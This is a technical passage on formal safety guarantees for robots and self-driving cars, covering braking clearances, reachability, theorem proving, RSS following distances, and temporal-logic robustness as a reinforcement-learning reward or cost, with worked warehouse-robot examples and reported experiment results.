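| Robot's speed | Pillar | Forklift, passive safety | Forklift, passive friendly safety |
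|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.65 m | 1.05 m | 2.55 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.91 m | 1.56 m | 3.06 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.81 m | 2.96 m | 4.46 m |

Passive friendly safety guarantees that the forklift can stop in time, but not that its driver will stop it. The designer also has to know more about the forklift, because overestimating its brakes makes the distance too short.

Greater caution slows the robot down. In an example from Mitsch and colleagues, if obstacles may approach at 1 m/s, the robot has to slow from 1.48 to 0.77 m/s in the corridor and from 0.61 to 0.12 m/s in the doorway just to meet passive safety. Passive safety can even require a robot to stop because a forklift is close behind it, although driving on would increase the distance between them. For places with lanes, Mitsch and colleagues therefore define passive orientation safety, which makes the robot responsible only for obstacles it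 can see. But the robot has to be able to stop within the area it can see, because someone may be standing just outside it.

### Speed limits need room as well

The rule for the slow zone, G(inZone → v ≤ 0.5), mentions no distance, but the robot has to start slowing down before it reaches the zone. The derivation is the same as for the pillar, except that the braking ends at 0.5 m/s. If the robot accelerates for one period from 2 m/s, it covers 0.205 m and reaches 2.1 m/s. Slowing from there to 0.5 m/s takes (2.1² − 0.5²)/4 = 1.04 m, so the robot must react 1.25 m before the boundary, measured from its front edge. Inside the zone, it may choose full acceleration only at 0.4 m/s or less, since it gains 0.1 m/s before it can decide again.

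*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) treats speed limits as part of the route. A planner gives the robot a series of waypoints, each with a range of speeds the robot must be within when it arrives. This works well at the boundary of the slow zone but doesn't fully cover the inside, where the limit applies at every moment and not just at the waypoints.

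### Control-invariant sets

The pillar and the slow zone are two cases of the same idea. For a rule that requires some predicate to hold always, a set of states is control-invariant if

- the predicate is true in every state of the set, and
- in every state of the set, the agent has some action that keeps the system inside the set, whatever the surroundings do within the limits of the model.

A robot that starts in such a set can keep the rule forever by choosing one of these actions at each step. The set of all states with d ≥ 0.5 is not control-invariant, because it includes the lost state at 1.0 m and 2 m/s. For a robot driving towards the pillar, the states with d ≥ 0.5 + v²/(2b) form a control-invariant set, since full braking keeps the robot inside it. The clearance formula gives the states from which the robot can accelerate for one period and end up inside this set.

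The largest control-invariant set contains every state from which the rule can still hold. In principle, a computer can find it by elimination. It starts with all states that satisfy the predicate and removes those in which every action leads out of the set. Some of the remaining states may have depended on the removed ones, so it repeats the step until nothing changes. The lost state goes in the third round:

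| Round | Removed state | State after 0.1 s of full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 m at 1.6 m/s | 0.49 m at 1.4 m/s, which breaks the rule |
| 2 | 0.81 m at 1.8 m/s | 0.64 m at 1.6 m/s |
| 3 | 1.00 m at 2.0 m/s | 0.81 m at 1.8 m/s |

The same method works for rules with deadlines if the system's state includes the automaton's state. Under the rule about slowing down near people, a robot in the automaton's state "waiting k" has 11 − k samples left to get below 0.3 m/s. It can slow down by 0.2 m/s before each sample, so its speed must be below 0.3 + 0.2(11 − k), which is 2.3 m/s in "waiting 1". If a person can step out from behind a shelf at any moment, the robot must therefore always stay below 2.3 m/s, a limit that doesn't appear in the formula.

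Control-invariant sets for separate rules cannot always be combined into a control-invariant set for all the rules together. The warehouse rules are compatible because braking helps the agent keep both. A rule against driving too slowly, like the one on German motorways, can require acceleration in a state where the distance rule requires braking. The designer then has to compute one set for the combined rule, and that set may be empty.

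### Computing the set without a formula

The braking formula exists because the robot's motion is simple. For an aircraft, a robot arm or a car on ice, there may be no such formula, and the designer has to compute a control-invariant set another way.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives each state a number M, the smallest margin over the rest of the trajectory if the agent acts as well as possible and the surroundings act as badly as possible. In discrete time, M satisfies

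M(s) = min( d(s) − 0.5, maxₐ min_w M(s′) )

where s′ is the state that follows s after the agent's action a and a disturbance w, such as a step taken by a person. The margin cannot exceed the present one, d − 0.5, nor the best margin that the agent can secure from the next state on. A computer starts with M = d − 0.5 everywhere and applies the equation until the numbers stop changing. In continuous time, the equation becomes a partial differential equation of the type named after Hamilton and Jacobi. The states with M ≥ 0 form the largest control-invariant set. For the robot driving towards the pillar, M is d − 0.5 − v²/(2b) in continuous time, so the lost state has M = −0.5.

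This method handles curved boundaries and worst-case opponents, but it normally stores M on a grid over the whole state space. With 100 grid points per quantity, distance and speed need 10,000 values. A robot moving on a flat floor has two coordinates, a heading and a speed, so it needs 100 million. Adding one person's two coordinates raises this to a trillion, or four terabytes at four bytes per value. A grid also introduces rounding errors near the boundary of the set, where they matter most.

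Set-based reachability tracks whole sets of states as simple shapes, such as boxes or polytopes (shapes with flat sides), instead of using a grid. Suppose the robot is between 2.0 and 2.1 m from the pillar, drives at between 1.9 and 2.0 m/s, and brakes fully. After 0.1 s, its distance is between 1.81 and 1.92 m and its speed is between 1.7 and 1.8 m/s. The program repeats the calculation until the robot stands still. If no box crosses the half-metre limit, braking from any state in the first box keeps the rule. For simple motion, this method can handle many more quantities than a grid can. However, the boxes include combinations of distance and speed that cannot occur, and over a long horizon this excess can grow until the program rejects safe trajectories. The calculation also covers only a limited time, so it needs a safe end state, such as a standstill.

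A designer can also propose a set of safe positions and speeds and then check that it works. Vukosavljev, Jansen and colleagues (2016) did this in *Safe and Robust Robot Maneuvers Based on Reach Control* for a quadrocopter that flew from side to side in a room. They limited its position to 2.5 m either side of the centre and its speed to 2 m/s. They also needed a third constraint, because the position limit alone would have let it fly at the wall at full speed. The quadrocopter had to be at least 1.3 m from the position limit at 2 m/s, and 0.65 m at 1 m/s. True braking distances follow a curve, but the method requires straight boundaries. They cut the region of allowed positions and speeds into triangles and chose a control command at each corner. Because the motion inside a triangle is a linear mixture of the motion at its corners, a few inequalities at the corners show that the quadrocopter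 can't leave through the wrong side. The controller worked on the real quadrocopter. They name high-dimensional systems as the main difficulty, because dividing the region into the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles is much more complicated.

### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

Mitsch and colleagues obtained their clearances by theorem proving, in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. They used differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. It describes such a system as a program whose instructions include differential equations. The warehouse robot's program, in outline, is a loop:

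1. Brake, or accelerate if the clearance is large enough.
2. Move according to the laws of motion for at most ε seconds.

For a program α, [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one. The loop may end after any number of rounds, and the motion may end at any instant within a round, so a proof of [α]φ covers every moment of the trip. This makes [α]φ the counterpart of "always φ" in temporal logic. Passive friendly safety needs both kinds of formula because every run of the robot must leave room for the obstacle, and at least one run of the obstacle must end in a safe stop.

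To prove something about a loop that can run forever, Mitsch and colleagues use an invariant, a condition that each round preserves. For the stationary obstacle it is d > v²/(2b), with d here measured up to contact. The proof has to establish that

- the invariant is true at the start,
- if it is true before a round, it is true after it, and
- whenever it is true, the robot is not touching the obstacle.

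The second part uses the clearance formula. Braking preserves the invariant by itself, and acceleration preserves it because the robot accelerates only if the clearance covers one period.

The proof for stationary obstacles has 12 lines of instructions, which the theorem prover KeYmaera X expanded to about 30,000 steps and checked in 89 seconds on an ordinary computer. The proofs for passive friendly safety and passive orientation safety took 407 and 1,006 seconds to check. The theorems hold for all values of A, b, ε and V because these remain symbols, so a robot with better brakes needs no new proof. The theorems also cover any control program whose decisions pass the clearance test, including a neural network.

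The running times do not include human work. If the prover cannot find an invariant automatically, a person has to supply it. The arithmetic also takes a lot of computation for detailed models. In the experience of Bohrer and colleagues, reachability analysis usually offers more automation, while theorem proving gives guarantees for unlimited time and space.

A proved clearance can also be too short for a real robot if the proof's model of motion is inaccurate. Bohrer and colleagues describe a toy model in which a robot can set its speed instantly. In that model, the distance the robot travels in one period at top speed is provably enough clearance. For the warehouse robot, that would be 0.2 m at 2 m/s, but it would actually need 1.31 m.

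### Following distance and the flow of traffic

On a road, the distance the agent needs depends mostly on what other drivers might do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) addresses this question with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye. No car can rule out every accident, because a car with others in front, behind and on both sides cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. RSS is therefore designed so that a car never causes an accident, and it makes the legal duty of care precise through assumptions about how badly other drivers can reasonably be expected to behave.

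The first of its five rules is not to hit anyone from behind. The car may accelerate during its response time ρ and then brakes, while the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as the rules assume it can. The minimum gap is

d_min = vρ + Aρ²/2 + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead)

or zero if this is negative. With a stationary vehicle ahead, the last term vanishes and the rest equals the clearance of Mitsch and colleagues, with ρ in place of ε. Without acceleration during the response time, it is the safe distance from the formalised German motorway rules.

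If the gap becomes too small, the car has to brake at a rate of at least b once the response time is over and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead doesn't drive backwards or brake harder than b_lead. A car can apply the rule to each other vehicle separately and obey the strictest resulting limit on acceleration. They point out that this could fail if the rule also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, because the car could then have to brake and speed up at the same time.

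Two cars at 30 m/s again serve as the example to show how much the assumptions matter. The calculation uses the braking and reaction values from the motorway rules and assumes no acceleration during the response time.

| Assumption about the vehicle ahead | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| It brakes at 10.5 m/s² at most | 11 m |
| It may stop instantly | 54 m |
| It may turn round instantly and approach at 30 m/s | 153 m |

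The last row is passive safety as Mitsch and colleagues define it, which suits a warehouse with people walking around better than a motorway. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject even the middle row, because treating every car ahead as stationary would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They also argue that a very defensive car would confuse human drivers. But the 11 m gap is safe only if the car ahead stops no faster than its brakes allow. If that car runs into a stationary lorry, it stops much faster, and the car behind would probably hit it.

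The balance between caution and traffic flow therefore depends on a few numbers, above all b_lead, which the mathematics can't determine. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them, with different values for wet or icy roads. An advantage is that the accepted risk is then open to public discussion. However, a car that complies fully with RSS can still crash if someone else brakes harder than the regulator assumed.

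*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS states its rules without a formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences systematically. *Formal verification* of a car's decisions needs such a logic as well as equations of motion. The paper proposes deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to express that a car must not drive aggressively but may drive assertively. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) instead translates RSS into differential dynamic logic and proves in KeYmaera X that cars following it in the same lane do not collide. The proof carries over to Python code generated from the model, which makes it possible to test in simulation whether cars move as the model assumes.

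## What does an agent learn when the formula becomes its reward or a cost?

A designer can use a rule written as a formula to compute a number for every run. The training algorithm treats this number as a reward for the agent to maximise or as a cost to keep below a limit. Unlike a shield, neither stops the agent from trying an unsafe action. How well the agent learns the rule depends largely on how the number summarises a run.

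### Robustness

The usual number is robustness, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, give the standard definition, which builds the robustness of a formula from the robustness of its parts:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(state) ≥ 0 | the value of f at t |
| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two robustness values |
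| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two robustness values |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the largest value, over all t′ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of two numbers: the robustness of ψ at t′, and the smallest robustness of φ from t to t′ |

"And" and "always" take the minimum of their parts' values because every part has to hold. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because only one part has to hold. The run satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

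For the warehouse robot, the predicate d ≥ 0.5 has robustness d − 0.5, and v ≤ 0.5 has robustness 0.5 − v. For the label "inZone", we can use z, the robot's depth in the slow zone in metres, which is negative outside the zone. The speed rule, "if in the zone, then slow", means "outside the zone or slow", so its robustness at each moment is the larger of −z and 0.5 − v.

Suppose the robot drives past the pillar and clips a corner of the zone, and a program records five samples one second apart:

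| Sample | d (m) | z (m) | v (m/s) | d − 0.5 | −z | 0.5 − v | Larger of −z and 0.5 − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

"Always" takes the smallest value in a column. The distance rule scores 0.1 because the robot came within 0.6 m of the pillar. The speed rule scores −0.1 because the robot drove at 0.6 m/s inside the zone in sample 4. The formula that joins both rules with "and" also scores −0.1.

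The distance rule's score means that even if the sensor had misjudged every distance by up to 0.1 m, the robot would still have kept the rule at all five samples.

### Metres against metres per second

In sample 4, the speed rule compares −0.3 metres with −0.1 metres per second, a comparison with no physical meaning. If the designer measures speed in kilometres per hour instead, −0.1 becomes −0.36, and −0.3 is the larger number. The run still violates the rule, but the score now depends on the robot's depth in the zone. With this change of unit, an agent would learn from this sample to leave the zone rather than to slow down.

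The usual fix is to divide each quantity by a typical size before comparing them. The designer might treat half a metre as equivalent to a quarter of a metre per second. The comparison at sample 4 is then between −0.6 and −0.4, and the robot should slow down. Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so the verdict on the run stays correct at any scale. But the scale affects which violations the agent works hardest to avoid, and the formula doesn't specify it, so the designer has to choose it, much like the weight of a collision penalty.

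### One moment decides the score

The speed rule's score of −0.1 comes entirely from sample 4. If the robot had also driven at 0.59 m/s in sample 3, it would have broken the rule twice, and the score would still be −0.1. Similarly, an agent that improves its driving in every sample except sample 4 gets the same reward. This is a serious problem for learning when a run has 600 samples and the agent gets one number at the end.

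Smoothing helps by replacing the minimum with a formula to which every sample contributes. A common choice for the numbers x₁ to xₙ is

smooth minimum = −(1/k) · ln(e^(−k·x₁) + … + e^(−k·xₙ))

where a larger k gives a result closer to the true minimum. With k = 10, the speed rule scores −0.12. Sample 4 now accounts for 79% of the score's sensitivity to small changes, and samples 3 and 5 for about 11% each, so the agent gets some credit for improving them.

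The smooth minimum is always below the true minimum. With k = 10, the distance rule scores 0.06 instead of 0.1, which is harmless. With k = 2, it scores −0.40, although the robot followed the rule throughout. Heavy smoothing spreads the credit more evenly but makes the score a less reliable test of whether the robot followed the rule. A smoothed maximum of the same type is always above the true maximum, so for a formula that contains "or" or "eventually", a positive smoothed score doesn't prove that the run satisfied the formula.

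### The score depends on the past

At sample 5, the robot is outside the zone and 0.9 m from the pillar. If it has kept the speed rule so far, a new violation of 0.05 m/s would turn a positive score negative. If it has already exceeded the limit by 0.1 m/s, the same violation would not change the score. The best action can therefore depend on what happened earlier, so position and speed alone are no longer a Markov state.

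To score an "always" rule, it is enough to remember the worst margin so far. Zheng and colleagues use this margin to split the score into a cost for each step, equal to the amount the step adds to the worst violation so far. If a run has violations of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.3, in that order, the costs are 0.1, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the worst violation of 0.3. The agent gets feedback at the moment of the mistake instead of at the end of the run. But a violation smaller than an earlier one, like the second one here, adds no cost.

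Rules with time windows need more memory. Aksaray and colleagues, who brought robustness into reinforcement learning in 2016, added a segment of the recent trajectory to the state. In the warehouse, the robot must slow down within a second of a person's arrival and stay slow for three seconds, so the rule has a horizon of 40 samples. Storing four values for each sample (distance to the pillar, depth in the zone, speed and distance to the nearest person) would give the network 160 numbers. Later methods store flags that record which parts of the formula the run has already satisfied. According to Meng and colleagues, trajectory segments and flags both work only for formulas with at most two layers of temporal operators.

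### A high average can hide violations

Li and colleagues also derived rewards from temporal logic in 2017, and robustness has been a standard reward since. An agent that maximises expected robustness does not necessarily maximise its chance of keeping the rule, though. Suppose one policy always passes the pillar with a margin of 0.1 m. Another passes with a margin of 0.9 m on 60% of trips and comes 0.2 m too close on the other 40%. Its average is

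0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.46

so the agent prefers it, although it breaks the rule on two trips out of five. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, give this as their reason for maximising the probability of satisfaction and using average robustness only to evaluate the result.

A designer can reduce this problem by capping the score, for example at 0.1 m, since a larger margin is of little use. The second policy then averages 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.02, so the first policy scores higher. The capped score still lets the agent offset violations with positive margins.

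### Choosing the times first

Many tasks combine a safety rule with places to visit. The warehouse robot might have to reach both its dock and a shelf within 60 seconds, and always stay at least half a metre from the pillar. An agent whose only reward is the robustness of the whole run has to find a successful order and timing by chance.

Meng and colleagues make this easier by choosing the times before the robot moves. Their method, TGPO, has two levels:

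1. The upper level assigns a time to every "eventually", for example the shelf at second 20 and the dock at second 45.
2. The lower level is a policy that takes these times as an input and learns to reach each place on schedule.

Once the times are fixed, the task is a list of subgoals, and the agent can get a reward at every step for approaching the current one. The state also contains a clock, the number of subgoals reached, and a flag for each avoidance rule showing whether the run has broken it. The upper level picks promising times using the critic, a second network that predicts how much reward a schedule will bring. These predictions can also reveal more than one solution. When a simulated four-legged robot had two places to visit, the critic predicted high reward for two separate groups of schedules, one for each order of visits.

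Meng and colleagues tested which parts of the reward matter. The task was to steer a simple simulated vehicle on a plane under ten different formulas:

| Reward | Runs that satisfied the formula |
|---|---|
| Robustness only | 11.73% |
| Robustness and avoidance penalty | 46.85% |
| Robustness, avoidance penalty and progress | 49.80% |
| Robustness, avoidance penalty and distance to the subgoal | 84.59% |
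| Full method | 88.99% |

All of these agents had the clock and the flags. In the version that reached 84.59%, removing the flags cut success to 47.51%, and removing both cut it to 11.43%. A good score therefore helps little if the agent lacks the memory to act on it.

On harder systems, the full method succeeded in 86.46% of runs with a simulated quadrotor and 61.57% with the four-legged robot, while most older methods stayed below 10%. The comparison favoured the older methods, which could keep the best of ten attempts from each starting point. On the simple vehicle, however, the 2016 method of storing a trajectory segment reached 84.11%, close to TGPO's 87.53%.

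These percentages count a run as successful only if it reaches its goals and avoids the forbidden regions, so they don't separate unsafe failures from late ones. As before, the reward weights also determine how much a safety violation counts against progress toward the goals. In three of the five test environments, the agent earns 20 points for reaching a subgoal. If it breaks an avoidance rule, it loses 3 points at each remaining step and forfeits the bonus for a clean finish. A violation near the end of a run therefore loses the agent fewer points than the same violation at the start.

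TGPO doesn't yet cover formulas with "or", or formulas that nest an "eventually" inside an "always". The rule that the robot must slow down within one second whenever a person comes near has both features. Meng and colleagues tested it with at most five time variables and did not prove that training finds the best policy.

### Rewards from automata

An automaton can supply both the memory and the reward. The designer adds the automaton's state to the agent's observations, as with the timed rule about people near the robot, and assigns points to the automaton's transitions. The agent might earn 1 point for reaching the shelf and lose 1 point for entering the state "violated". The reward then depends only on the current state and action, so standard learning algorithms apply. Sadigh and colleagues used this idea for their 2014 reward.

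These rewards are rare, so learning is slow. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) point out in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* that an untrained agent in a complex environment seldom reaches a state that earns any reward. Many automaton methods also enforce safety only by ending the run when the agent breaks the rule, which stops it from earning more. This is a weak deterrent for an agent that would not have earned much anyway. If the agent loses a point every second and is far from the shelf, it can even save points by hitting the pillar and ending the run.

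Ordinary automata also have no clock, and the counter for the timed rule works only if samples arrive at regular intervals. Bozkurt and colleagues translate an STL formula into a timed automaton, which can read and reset a clock. When a person comes near the robot, the automaton starts a new copy of itself with the clock at zero. The robot must be moving slowly at some point before this copy's clock passes one second, while the original continues to check for other people. The run satisfies the formula only if every copy ends in an accepting state. The agent observes the state and clock of every copy, which is exactly the information about the past that still affects whether the run satisfies the formula.

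The method accounts for robustness by deliberately treating the predicates as uncertain. In the paper's main example, a vehicle must stay within one metre of the position 4 m and, whenever it leaves this region, return within one second (units added here). At 3.1 m the vehicle is just inside, but the automaton counts it as inside with a probability of only 0.6, as if the measurement might be slightly off. The remaining 0.4 is split equally between a copy that tracks the vehicle's return and the original, which continues monitoring. Only 0.8 of the probability is then in a state that earns a reward, so the vehicle gets 0.08 points instead of the full 0.1. It would earn the full amount if it stayed farther inside the region.

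Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1, the highest possible, satisfies the formula with probability 1. An expected return of 0.98 does not guarantee this, and a neural network trained on samples will rarely reach exactly 1.

In the experiments, agents controlled five simulated machines, including a cart with a pole and several robot arms. Each agent had to move a point past 3, then past −3, and never beyond 6 in either direction. The highest possible robustness was 1.5, because at 4.5 the point is 1.5 from both the 3 it must pass and the 6 it must not pass. The new method soon satisfied this formula in every run. The alternatives received the robustness score at each step and had either a record of past observations or a network with its own learned memory. They did worse on four of the five machines.

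The difference grew when Bozkurt and colleagues added a deadline requiring the point to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The alternatives then did much worse, even when given all 500 past observations, while the new method still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all runs. A version without the uncertain predicates satisfied the rules about as often, but usually with smaller margins. It seems that the automaton's memory explains most of the success and that robustness mainly adds a safety margin.

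The list of copies has a fixed length, which was 50 in the experiments. Once it is full, the program discards new entries and the agent permanently loses the reward attached to them. A rule that people constantly trigger in a busy warehouse could fill the list, although Bozkurt and colleagues suggest merging similar entries.

### Rewards from geometry and models of motion

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, remove the formula from training altogether. Before training, a program converts it into a tube, which is a region of allowed states that moves and changes size over time. The program chooses the tube so that any trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the formula. For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at each step is

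k · (r(t) − distance from the robot to c(t))

with a positive constant k. It is highest at the centre, zero at the edge and negative outside. The agent needs only its own state and the time, because the tube already contains the deadlines and the order of visits.

For the warehouse robot, the tube might run past the pillar with its centre 1.0 m away, where its radius can be at most 0.5 m. At that radius, a robot 0.3 m off the centre line receives a reward of 0.2k, however complicated the original formula was.

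Jagabathula and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to stay in one region from second 15 to second 20, reach another between seconds 33 and 35, and avoid two obstacles. Computing the tube took about a minute, and training took about an hour. They also trained a simulated spacecraft that stayed within its limit on control effort, while an earlier tube method without learning exceeded it.

Their third system, a cart with a swinging pole, briefly left its tube between seconds 10 and 12, then recovered. Jagabathula and colleagues consider this recovery an advantage, since some controllers fail completely once they are outside the tube. They also acknowledge that leaving the tube could cause a collision, and they leave hard safety guarantees to future work.

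The excursion is consistent with the reward, which the agent adds up over the whole run. A robot that is 0.2 m outside the tube for five steps loses as much reward as it gains by driving 0.01 m closer to the centre for 100 steps. Robustness has the opposite problem because it depends only on the worst moment. A tube also commits the robot to one way of satisfying the formula. If a person blocks the aisle, the agent loses reward for taking another safe route.

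*System III* (Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate, 2023) checks one predicted step at a time. It expresses safety rules in first-order logic, which has no temporal operators, and measures distances in the state space with a norm. One rule requires the agent to stay at least a certain distance from an object or, if it is closer, to stay below a speed limit. A network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. The agent gets 1 extra point if the predicted state satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise.

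Barez and colleagues report safer exploration and faster learning in standard simulated tasks. However, the reward is as coarse as a collision penalty, since distances of 0.51 m and 2 m earn the same point. In the example of the gap beside the pillar, one step too close would lose the agent 1 point, while the shortcut saves time worth 10 points. Every safe step also earns a point, so a robot that decides ten times a second can collect 10 extra points by taking one second longer. The prediction may also be wrong when the agent needs it most. In one of their examples, a robot crossing a slippery grid lands in a random neighbouring cell 15% of the time, but its model initially predicts that every move will succeed.

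A prediction one step ahead is also too short for a robot that needs a metre to brake. A designer with a model of continuous motion and discrete decisions, such as the one behind the braking clearances, can use it to build a better score. For the warehouse robot, this could be the margin d − 0.5 − v²/(2b) from the reachability calculation, which turns negative as soon as the robot can no longer stop in time. As a reward, it penalises the robot for approaching the pillar too fast, before it gets too close. This makes learning easier because the feedback comes soon after the mistake, but the agent can still drive too fast and accept the lower reward.

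### Costs with a budget

A designer can also separate safety from reward by using a constrained Markov decision process, which has both a reward function and a cost function. The agent must maximise its expected return while keeping its expected total cost within a limit. The designer sets this limit, and the training algorithm calculates the penalty for cost.

The standard algorithm uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is the current price of one unit of cost. It repeats two steps:

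1. The agent improves its policy for the objective: return − λ · (cost − budget).
2. The algorithm replaces λ with λ + η · (cost − budget), or with zero if the result is negative. Here η is a fixed step size.

The multiplier λ rises while the agent's cost exceeds the budget and falls while it stays below. In the earlier example, the gap saves 10 points but leads to a violation in 5% of attempts. Suppose each violation has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.01 violations per trip, and η is 1,000. At first λ is zero, so the robot takes the gap, and its expected cost of 0.05 exceeds the budget by 0.04. This raises λ by 40 per round. When λ reaches 200, the expected penalty equals the 10 points that the gap saves, and after one more round the robot switches to the detour. The algorithm thus finds by trial the same threshold of 200 that a designer could calculate only by knowing the 5% risk.

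The penalty falls by 10 per round because the robot is below its violation budget. Four rounds later the penalty is back at 200, and the robot takes the gap again. In the long run the robot takes the gap in one round out of five, which gives exactly 0.01 violations per trip. An agent that maximises its return will therefore use its whole violation budget if violations increase that return.

### An average is not "always"

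Suppose a designer allows 25 violating steps per 1,000. A robot that decides every 0.1 s may then spend 2.5 of every 100 seconds too close to the pillar. The formula G(d ≥ 0.5) allows no violating steps. The designer's limit also applies to the average over many trips. If the robot keeps its distance on 39 trips of 1,000 steps and stands right beside the pillar for the whole of the 40th, it averages exactly 25 violating steps per trip, which is within the limit.

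A designer can instead limit the probability that a run contains any violation. With a cost of 1 for such a run and a budget of 0.01, the robot may break the rule on up to 1% of trips. Like a risk per minute, this risk accumulates. At the 1% limit, the probability of at least one violation in 100 independent trips is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so a robot that makes 100 deliveries a day would break the rule on most days.

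A limit on expected cost matches the formula only if it is zero, which allows no violations. The penalty weight then never falls during training, but it can rise without limit if the agent cannot avoid every violation. The algorithm also estimates costs from a finite number of runs, so it can miss rare violations. If the true risk is 0.5% per run, a batch of 200 runs has about a 37% chance of containing no violations. The constraint describes the policy at the end of training, so the agent may break the rule many times while the penalty weight is still rising.

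### Constraining the worst moment

At the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Manganaris and colleagues presented a method that constrains the worst future margin instead of a sum of costs. They argue that the sum is the wrong quantity for safety, because predicting it requires the agent to estimate how often it will break the rule over the rest of the run. For a rule with "always", the agent only needs to know whether it will break the rule at all.

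The agent learns two functions of the current state and action. One predicts the reward still to come, and the other, Q, predicts the smallest safety margin over the rest of the run. Among the actions with Q above zero, the agent chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. Training moves Q towards the target

γ_c · min(c, Q′) + (1 − γ_c) · c

where c is the present margin and Q′ is the predicted worst margin from the next state on. At γ_c = 0, the target contains only the present margin. As γ_c rises towards 1 during training, it becomes the smaller of the present margin and the worst future one. This is the recursion of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with experience in place of a known model.

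If Q is correct, the warehouse robot, moving at 2 m/s and 1.65 m from the pillar, would rule out accelerating or holding its speed and choose between half and full braking. An automaton supplies the margin c, so the safety condition can change during the task. For example, the robot might have to avoid an area only until it has collected a box.

The experiments used a moving point, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, all simulated. The obstacles existed only in the formula, so the agents could drive through them. For the task "reach the goal and never enter the region", Manganaris and colleagues compared their method with two others:

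| Method | Point | Quadcopter | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint on the worst margin | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Penalty of 1,000 points per unsafe step | 0% | 15% | 8.8% |
| End of the run after a violation | 3.8% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

The method with the penalty did well when there was no region to avoid. It completed a task with two goals in 100%, 92.5% and 76.2% of runs, so its failures here have to do with the safety rule. Since the methods also differ in other ways, Manganaris and colleagues tested the constraint separately by replacing the worst margin with the usual sum of costs and keeping the rest of their method. Success over the tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of the four budgets they tried for the sum.

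The average of 75.4% hides large differences between training runs. In one task, the point had to avoid a region until it reached its first goal, and the average success rate over five training runs was 60%, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points. That spread is possible only if three of the trained policies succeeded every time and two never did. A designer therefore has to test each trained policy, because a good average for the method is weak evidence that any particular policy works.

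Manganaris and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best policy if the numbers of states and actions are finite, but the proof does not cover neural networks on continuous states. The constraint also applies only to the average over trips. A policy whose worst margin is 0.2 m on 90% of trips and −0.5 m on the other 10% averages 0.13 m, so it meets the constraint but breaks the rule on one trip in ten. This matters less in a simulator where the same action always has the same effect.

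Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to visit three points in a cabinet without touching the wall or table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs and then worked on the real arm. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly, and the researchers name inaccurate simulations and incomplete observations as open problems.

### Several agents and one rule

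If three robots carry a box and it hits a pillar, the whole team incurs the cost, but penalising all three equally can make things worse. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which one robot should push the box sideways around an obstacle while the other two keep pushing forward. With equal penalties, all three change course and the team gets stuck.

Their method, SafeDiSTL, divides the cost among the robots in proportion to their influence. A differentiable simulator calculates each robot's influence at a given moment, which is how much the smoothed robustness of the whole run would change if that robot had acted slightly differently. If the worst violation grows by 0.1 m and the influences are 3, 1 and 1, the robots receive costs of 0.18, 0.06 and 0.06, which average 0.1. The weight on the cost is a Lagrange multiplier, which still depends on the team's undivided cost.

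In simulated transport tasks, Zheng and colleagues compared this with an established multiplier method that gives every robot the same cost. They also included agents without any constraint:

| Obstacles | Method | No contact | Goal reached | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No constraint | 10.4% | 75.7% | 8.8% |
| 1 | Equal costs | 33.4% | 33.9% | 7.0% |
| 1 | SafeDiSTL | 82.0% | 42.2% | 35.6% |
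| 2 | No constraint | 4.5% | 38.6% | 2.5% |
| 2 | Equal costs | 22.8% | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| 2 | SafeDiSTL | 55.4% | 23.8% | 16.2% |
| 3 | No constraint | 2.6% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 | Equal costs | 21.2% | 17.1% | 2.2% |
| 3 | SafeDiSTL | 17.4% | 13.1% | 3.5% |

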